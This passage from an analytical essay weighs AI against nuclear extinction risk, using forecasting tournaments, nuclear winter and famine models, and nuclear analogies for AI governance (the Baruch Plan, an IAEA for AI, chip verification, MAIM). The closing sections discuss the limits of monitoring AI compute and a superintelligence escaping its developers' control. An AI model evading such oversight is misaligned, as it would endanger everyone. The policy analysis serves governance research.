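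A constant annual rate is an even worse assumption for AI catastrophe than for nuclear catastrophe. The superforecasters' forecasts in the tournament imply an average risk of nuclear catastrophe of about 0.06% a year until 2030 and about 0.04% a year between 2050 and 2100. For AI catastrophe, the average rises from about 0.001% a year until 2030 to about 0.03% a year after 2050. Extending the pre-2030 AI rate to 2100 would give a total risk of about 0.1%, roughly one-twentieth of what the superforecasters forecast.

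Yearly rates also show how imprecise these numbers are. Forecasts by superforecasters in 2022 imply a yearly risk of about 0.05% that nuclear weapons will kill 10% of humanity. Forecasts by another group of superforecasters two years later imply about the same yearly risk that nuclear weapons will kill only 10 million people. Any war that kills 10% of humanity also kills 10 million people, so the smaller disaster should be noticeably more likely. The people and dates were different, but a twofold or threefold gap between forecasts like these is too small to be meaningful.

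### Who took part

Many people who study a danger for a living chose the work because the danger already worried them, though they may also understand it best. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted the institute's report as saying that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger.

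Another reader pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, such as AI ending humanity. Nobody has tested this, but the experts were clearly not a random sample of their professions.

The 2024 survey recruited specialists more systematically. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 people directly, advertised through professional organizations, and asked specialists to suggest colleagues who would disagree with them. They accepted only people with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 171 who qualified, 110 finished the survey. Still, most participants worked in universities or think tanks, very few had direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas, and the survey was only in English. Specialists in Moscow or Beijing might assess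 the risk of a war over Ukraine or Taiwan quite differently.

Superforecasters have a different weakness. Most of the evidence that some people can consistently forecast better than chance comes from questions one to six months ahead, where they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters can't practise on human extinction in this way, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk offers very slow feedback and few reliable early signs.

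### How the question affects the answer

Very small probabilities are hard to judge, and the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In one experiment, the institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was. Their estimates were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. One explanation is anchoring, since a percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 99, while examples of long odds suggest much rarer events.

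An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably influenced tournament participants less, because many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

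Anchoring distorts the estimated sizes of two risks more than their order, provided people answer both questions in the same way. If a percentage scale inflates every tiny estimate, it probably inflates the smallest ones the most. In that case, nuclear extinction would be even less likely relative to AI extinction than the medians suggest. Anchoring is probably a smaller problem for catastrophe, where the median probabilities by 2100 are all above 2%.

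### Why people who fear one danger fear others

Tournament participants who gave a high probability of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Knowledge of each technology alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Some people may believe that the world is fragile and that governments handle new dangers badly. Karger thinks such differences in worldview explain part of the disagreement about AI.

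This makes the specialist rows of the table harder to interpret, because they compare AI experts' views of AI with nuclear experts' views of nuclear weapons. If AI experts are more pessimistic in general, they would also have given higher figures for nuclear weapons than the nuclear experts did, and their higher figures for AI would partly reflect that pessimism. The superforecasters' figures do not have this problem, because the same people forecast both risks.

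Karger and colleagues found that neither specialists nor superforecasters changed their views much after four months of argument, although the institute had offered rewards for persuading others. The two groups came little closer to agreeing. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. People who were very concerned about AI overestimated how concerned everyone else was.

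The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

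Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow their disagreement. The two groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the best of these questions to close only about one point of that gap. Yet Karger says both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of disasters such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. A sceptic persuaded that AI was developing faster than expected might move much closer to the concerned group's estimate for this century.

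### Is a single ranking justified?

The forecasts give reasonable support to the claim that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists and superforecasters agreed on this, and the same superforecasters estimated both risks, so the gap between their estimates can't be the result of comparing different people. Faster progress in AI since 2022 strengthens the claim. But it rests on judgement alone, since neither AI nor nuclear weapons have caused anything close to extinction.

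The case that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to kill more than 10% of humanity this century is weaker. AI specialists put the chance of AI doing so at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. This ranks AI above nuclear weapons among the specialists but below them among the superforecasters. Both groups thought nuclear weapons were the more likely cause in the years up to 2030. However, these forecasts are four years old, and the forecasters expected slower progress in AI than has occurred.

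The two risks also overlap, since some tournament teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could kill people. In the 2023 project, a long war between major powers was one of the events that would most change the concerned group's estimate of AI risk, perhaps because it would lead governments to invest heavily in AI. Preventing such a war could therefore reduce both risks.

Donors could not decide what to fund from a ranking by likelihood alone, even a reliable one. After the tournament, superforecasters divided an imaginary extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and gave AI the largest share of both. But when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, they gave nuclear risk the most. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded at the time.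 Private giving to AI safety has grown so much since then that the same people might now give the largest share of the extra $10,000 to reducing nuclear risk.

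## Could a nuclear war end humanity?

The superforecasters' median estimates imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, and RAND's researchers thought people would probably survive even if states launched every warhead. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much food survivors would have. The explosions would kill people in and around the targets, but the main danger for everyone else is famine during a nuclear winter.

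In CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the announcement of a talk at Stanford University, Brian Toon writes that estimates of the deaths from a nuclear war range "from none to Earth's population". Toon is an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, fallout about a tenth as many, and environmental changes and the breakdown of society ten times as many as the explosions. The last figure is the hardest to calculate because it depends on a long chain of steps.

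### From explosions to soot

The effects of a nuclear war depend first on how many warheads explode and where. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, uses 2,000 in its largest scenario and assumes that countries would hold back half their stockpiles. Targets matter as much as numbers because a city contains far more to burn than the farmland around a missile silo. When the forecasting site Metaculus asked what share of warheads would hit cities and industry, the middle half of the forecasts in February 2024 ran from 4% to 63%.

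The next factor is how much material burns on each square metre. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a rising column of hot air pulls in wind from every side and carries smoke upwards. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. The National Academies warn that nobody has good measurements of the fuel in modern cities, that builders now use different materials than in 1945, and that scientists understand little about how rubble burns.

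How long smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot there can block sunlight for years. The soot can also keep rising, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it.

Scientists have observed smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 rising into the stratosphere, where it spread around the world and lasted for months. But each of those episodes involved at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while estimates for a nuclear war start at 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much.

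### The dispute over soot

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team calculated that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes, but that the vast majority would stay below about 12 kilometres, where weather would remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

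Toon, Alan Robock and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team's simulated fire never became a firestorm because its fuel figures came from a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded city in India or Pakistan. The team ran new simulations with denser fuel and stood by its conclusion.

A 2020 study by Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, helps explain why the two sides got such different answers. They simulated the same war with different amounts of fuel. When 10 kilograms burned on each square metre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and the world did not cool, but with 160 kilograms, in fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. Even then, the soot blocked sunlight for only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

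Ross, a contributor to the magazine *Arms Control Today*, thinks the scientists' employers help explain the dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), he notes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while weapons laboratories have questioned it. He argues that a first strike makes no sense if burning an enemy's cities would also starve the attacker, and that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that allows for a first strike. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes participants in its 2022 tournament who suspected the opposite bias, saying that most nuclear winter research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control.

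Neither motive is evidence of how much flammable material Lahore contains. The Livermore study also fits Ross's account poorly, because in it scientists at a weapons laboratory described conditions in which the world would cool.

Whether a nuclear war would cause a global famine could depend on which estimate of soot is right. One later calculation used two estimates of the soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power, and the higher was 68 times the lower. Dividing by 68 would reduce a forecast of 150 million tonnes of soot to about 2 million.

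### From soot to famine

Scientists disagree much less about what soot does once it reaches the upper atmosphere. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes there in its own climate model, the effects were similar to those in earlier studies. The National Academies also describe the ability to simulate the climate as robust compared with other parts of the chain.

In 2022 a Rutgers-led team that included Robock and Toon combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go without food after a nuclear war. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

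| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons, all on urban targets | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
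| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, temperatures fall by almost 15°C and crop calories drop by around 90% three to four years after the war.

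To estimate deaths from failed harvests, the team had to guess how people would behave. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and eat half the grain they normally feed to animals. Each country would then give as many people as possible the minimum needed to survive, 1,911 calories a day, and the rest would get nothing.

The end of trade accounts for many of the deaths. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would have no food. But the team calculated that everyone could survive the same war if countries shared food equally, people ate all the animal feed and households wasted nothing. With 150 million tonnes of soot, even those measures would provide only about 1,080 calories per person per day, less than a resting body uses.

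The estimates leave out some measures that would save lives, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper from the group Moniz used to run, warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause water and power systems to fail far from the explosions.

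The war in which 5.3 billion people starve is close to a worst case. In that scenario, 4,400 warheads hit urban targets, more than the roughly 4,012 that all nine nuclear powers now keep on missiles or at bomber bases. The team also ran its climate model only once for each war except the smallest, so the study does not show how much its results would vary between runs, let alone between different models.

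### What the official reviews conclude

The National Academies concluded that scientists cannot predict precisely what a particular nuclear war would do, because uncertainties build up at each step from the fighting to its effects on ecosystems and societies. In their judgement, scientists know least about how a war would be fought, how fires would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The Academies did not run their own simulations or endorse an estimate of deaths, and their study excluded radioactive fallout. They mainly recommended that different research groups run the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

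At the launch, the National Academies also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. Its report therefore supports neither treating 5.3 billion deaths as a forecast nor dismissing nuclear winter.

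A scientific panel is studying the effects of nuclear war, including those on the climate and public health, after the UN General Assembly voted for the study in 2024. The panel has no conclusions yet and will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

Masao Tomonaga, one of the panel's deputy chairs, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the panel's first meeting, he told reporters that he wanted to use science to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Taken literally, that claim goes beyond even the Rutgers team's worst case.

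### Why some people would probably survive

In that worst case, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study starve. About 1.4 billion, roughly the world's population in the 1870s, would still have food, though the explosions and the breakdown of society would kill some of them. To reduce today's population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, a war would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

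Geography makes it very hard for a nuclear war to end humanity. The National Academies place every explosion in their scenarios in the Northern Hemisphere. If a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99% of their food, but Australia's output of major crops and fish would be about 24% higher than normal two years after the war. That increase may be too optimistic, because it depends heavily on how the model treats Australian wheat. The Rutgers team also expected refugees to arrive from hungrier countries. But Australia and New Zealand have about 33 million people, and if only one in a thousand survived, about 33,000 would be left, more than six times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

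Forecasters in the tournament also pointed to people in the Arctic and on isolated Pacific islands as possible survivors. Unequal access to food during a famine also makes extinction less likely. If the world produced 1,080 calories a day per person, everyone would eventually starve on equal shares, but more than half could live if some people took 1,911 calories each and left the others with nothing.

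Toon notes that an asteroid impact 66 million years ago caused physical changes similar to those a nuclear war could cause, but more extreme, and that about 75% of known species died out. Darkness and cold can therefore destroy whole species, but some mammals survived the impact without stored food, tools or any understanding of what was happening. Shulman points out that a war could also release engineered diseases, which could reach places that nuclear weapons would not.

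### A one-in-a-million assumption

The critic who argued with Shulman about indirect effects has produced one of the lowest estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war. He multiplied three probabilities:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food for everyone to survive, even if people share it equally;
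- a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage causes extinction.

The result is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. He then took the geometric mean of that figure and a much lower one from models of past wars, and arrived at 1 in 170 billion. A geometric mean gives very low numbers more influence than an ordinary average, which would have been about 1 in 3.6 billion.

The 1.31% comes from a Metaculus forecast of a 29% chance of nuclear use before 2050, and it is close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear use in the 79 years to 2023. The 4.22% comes from a simulation that combined forecasts of the number of warheads and their targets with the two conflicting estimates of soot. It covers only wars that would produce more than about 84 million tonnes of soot, the level above which the critic calculated that food would run short even if it were shared equally. It therefore excludes some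 mass famines, such as one in which a war produced 47 million tonnes of soot and left 2.5 billion people without food.

His estimates of the yearly risk and of the chance of a food shortage could both be too low, but only by a limited amount. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, so a constant yearly risk above 5%, about four times his figure, is unlikely. The chance of a food shortage cannot exceed 100%, which is about 24 times his figure. Raising both to those limits would make the final risk roughly 90 times higher. His estimate of the chance that a shortage causes extinction could be thousands of times too low, and no data rule that out.

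The critic based his figure of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A reader objected that this is the average risk across all years, not the risk in years of worldwide famine. If the figure were right for both, a nuclear war would add no risk. The critic replied that humans would be as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal only when food ran short. His reply explains why he chose the number but is not evidence that the number is right.

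He also cited a guess by Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 0.001% to 0.01% risk of extinction. Oman's range is 10 to 100 times higher, but it applies to a worse war than one that only just causes a shortage. The table uses the critic's first two figures, assumed constant for a century, and changes only the last one.

| Chance that the food shortage causes extinction | Chance of extinction this way within 100 years |
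| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the critic) | 1 in 19 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (top of Oman's range) | 1 in 190,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 190 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would require about a 2% chance that the shortage causes extinction, or less if his estimate includes some risk of an unrecoverable collapse. The superforecasters' median implies a chance slightly under 2%. Ord and the superforecasters could agree with the critic about everything up to the famine and still put the chance of extinction nearly 20,000 times higher than he does.

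Another reader argued that anyone unsure which figure is right should average the possible figures, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is 90% confident in 1 in a million but gives a 10% chance to 1 in 100 should use about 1 in 1,000, so a fairly small doubt about the critic's assumption makes the final risk about a thousand times higher. The critic has given good reasons to think extinction is unlikely after a nuclear war, but not that the chance is as low as 1 in a million.

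### Collapse and recovery

Humanity could survive a nuclear war but never recover from it, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. News reports can blur the difference. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) describes a study for the medical journal *The Lancet* in which 37 experts ranked those two dangers highest among 17 threats to health. The article's text says they could end humanity "as we know it", which is a weaker claim than the headline. The experts compared the threats by how many years of healthy life people would lose to them by 2100. By that measure, a war that killed nearly everyone would be almost as bad as extinction, whether or not the survivors rebuilt.

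Nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, so the evidence about recovery comes from smaller disasters. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. The population took roughly two centuries to recover, but towns, universities and governments continued. Hiroshima had returned to about its prewar population by the late 1950s. But the city could draw on help from the rest of Japan and from abroad, which might not be available after a global famine.

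Much of what people need to rebuild would survive. Suh estimated in 2023 that a Russian first strike, the largest any country could launch, could destroy up to 65,300 square kilometres, an area equal to about 3.4% of the world's urban land. Most of the world's libraries, workshops and machines would remain, although many would lack electricity, spare parts or people who knew how to use them.

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilization would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed the great majority of people. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which is one reason for optimism. Industry is less reassuring, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. Survivors might have to industrialize with scrap metal, wood and water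 power, which nobody has done on a large scale.

A permanent collapse therefore seems unlikely if a billion people survive, since that is more than were alive when the Industrial Revolution began. We can infer much less from the historical cases about whether a few thousand people on remote islands would recover.

### What evidence AI risk lacks

Researchers can check much of the chain from explosions to famine against past events. Doctors and engineers studied the effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. Satellites tracked the wildfire smoke into the stratosphere. The eruptions of Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the climate, and severe famines followed. Farmers know what cold does to wheat, and governments publish figures on how much food their countries grow and trade. Researchers could also narrow the dispute over soot by surveying the fuel in cities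 and testing rival models on the same fires.

There is no comparable evidence about how AI might cause extinction, only judgements such as the probabilities in Carlsmith's model. The amount of fuel in the world's cities limits how much soot a nuclear war can produce, but there is no similar physical limit for AI.

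## What nuclear history can teach about AI

Because there is so little direct evidence about AI, many people who worry about it look to nuclear weapons for guidance. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose part in building the atomic bomb later haunted him. Hassabis called for an international institution to govern AI, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly using them to make weapons. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) cite this exchange as an example of a comparison that they think misleads policymakers.

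The interviewer asked whether AI could be as destructive as the bomb. Hassabis answered with a method of control, which assumes that governments could monitor AI roughly as they monitor uranium. How destructive a technology is and how easily governments can monitor it are separate questions. An engineered pathogen might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but someone could make it in a small laboratory that inspectors of large facilities would never check. Governments inspect airliners very thoroughly, although no plane crash could threaten humanity. The 2023 statement on extinction risk is therefore not evidence that a nuclear-style treaty would work for AI, and AI would be no less dangerous if such a treaty proved impossible.

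In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND matched different kinds of AI with past technologies whose governance might suit them.

| Kind of AI | Possible model |
| --- | --- |
| Could cause grave and widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Could cause great harm but is easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |
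| Poses minimal risks | The Internet |

An AI system can move from one row to another. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which inspectors could visit. But if the developer publishes the finished model, or a thief copies it, other people can run it on far less hardware. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and warns that treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so cheaply.

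### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, has made the most systematic study of how people use the analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" alongside "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and found further works in the reference lists.

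Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Some works concern the early years of a powerful technology, when scientists can foresee a danger that does not exist yet. Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because their main ideas would leak even with wartime secrecy, and rivals would be too close behind for them to have time.

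Other works concern international strategy. In one, a 2022 model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues, investing in safety can sometimes increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The remaining areas are international institutions, for which the IAEA is the usual model, and domestic safety rules. Researchers working on domestic rules borrow from nuclear power regulation, which requires an operator to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Hatz found this group fairly optimistic, perhaps because a national regulator does not need a rival government's consent.

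Hatz also identified three uses of the analogy that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe a rivalry precisely, learn from policies that failed, or show that governments once took a radical idea seriously. She considers this her central finding and a reply to critics who dismiss the analogy because the technologies differ.

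But her selection rules favoured works that find the analogy useful. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no explicit recommendation for AI. These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but someone who thinks nuclear history has little to teach about AI has little reason to study a nuclear case closely or base a recommendation on it. Hatz does not say how many works each rule removed, and she cites several critics from magazines and newspapers separately. Her review is good evidence of how researchers who choose to use the analogy apply it, but not of how often it helps. Many of the 43 works do criticize particular attempts to apply nuclear lessons to AI, especially the idea of copying the IAEA.

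### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government considered giving them up. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, asked Oppenheimer and other experts for a plan. The experts assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and run every nuclear activity with military uses (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

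The experts also expected the authority to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. Such fuel was not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented President Truman at the UN, then changed the plan. The experts had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, whereas Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the permanent Security Council members' veto in atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything important. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

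Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. An arms race followed, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

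Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The American and Soviet governments had distrusted each other since early 1945 and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The failure is therefore weak evidence that international control could never have worked. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

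Proposals for an international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI resemble the Baruch Plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea in 2024, arguing that new technologies may need control on a similar scale. The order of steps would again be a problem. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets before the Americans disarmed, while Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before a working system of control existed. If the United States proposed a ban on any AI more capable than today's best, it would likewise be asking China to stop while it was behind.

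Hatz reports a similar lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, the leading powers are unlikely to reach a comparable agreement on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like.

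Some obstacles would be worse for AI. In 1946 atomic energy had almost no commercial use and only a few facilities, all owned by governments. An AI monopoly would have to take over or close data centres that private companies run for paying customers. A few things might be easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests.

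Enforcement would be no easier. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch fought hard over the veto, although it probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real penalty was war, whatever the voting rules. The same would be true today of enforcing a rule against China or the United States.

People have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, presented the plan's failure as useful preparation for the second round of strategic arms talks with Moscow. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a campaign group, stresses that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, concludes that partial, targeted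 enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe draw the more ambitious lesson that a crisis and a spectacular new technology can turn a plan that would normally look naive into official policy. All of these lessons are compatible with what happened in 1946, but one failure with so many causes cannot show which is the best guide to AI.

### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA began in 1957 with much more modest powers than Baruch's authority would have had. It does not own uranium mines or prevent states from building reactors. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations. It keeps accounts of the material, visits sites, monitors them with cameras, studies satellite images, and takes samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

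*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI and cites two successes. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovered undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway, and an Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed two of the Iranian sites in 2002, before inspectors visited them. The agency can't enforce compliance by itself, so detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

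An AI agency would most likely monitor "compute", meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Software is easy to hide, but advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The table compares chips with uranium from an inspector's point of view.

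| What an inspector would want to know | Uranium | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can sensors find smuggled material? | Often, because it is radioactive | No, chips emit nothing distinctive |
| Can a site visit reveal a banned use? | Yes, by measuring enrichment | Not from physical traces |
| Can someone copy the finished product? | No, every bomb needs more material | Yes, a trained model is a file |
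| Does the amount needed fall over time? | Only slightly | Yes, as algorithms improve |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out the problem of smuggling, but the lack of physical traces may be a bigger one. Power stations usually need less enriched uranium than bombs do, and inspectors can measure the difference. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre would find nothing comparable to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Engineers could instead build controls into the chips to report or block certain uses. That seems possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. Like the denatured fuel of 1946, it could also turn out to be a technical solution that does not work, even though a whole agreement depends on it.

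*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two tests from the IAEA. Inspectors check whether a government's declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning nothing is left out. Iran's declarations fell short mainly on completeness, but correctness could be harder to check with AI. Foreign intelligence services have a good chance of finding a very large data centre because it needs so much electricity and cooling, but the centre could still be running a forbidden training program under a harmless name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends concentrating chips in fewer places and monitoring them continuously.

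A limit on chips would also become weaker every year. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and better designs can lower that figure only so far. AI has no such minimum. If, for illustration, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system halved every year, a group that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, or governments would have to use the time they had gained to make AI safer.

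The IAEA's history suggests that gaining time would matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which supports an AI agency, notes that states agreed on the IAEA's model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. An AI agency that opened in 2027 and moved at the same pace would have its model in 2040. Companies might also object to inspections. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. As a compromise, inspectors could check only a random selection of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

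Mauricio Baker thinks these problems could be overcome. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, one of the 43 works in Hatz's review, he argued that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than checking past nuclear treaties, but only if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments started developing the methods and institutions well before signing a treaty.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

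Baruch's plan and the IAEA both depend on agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rival states could restrain each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

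Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate. Similarly, under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others would expect them to sabotage the project. They would have reason to do so because the state might succeed in dominating them, or might lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone.

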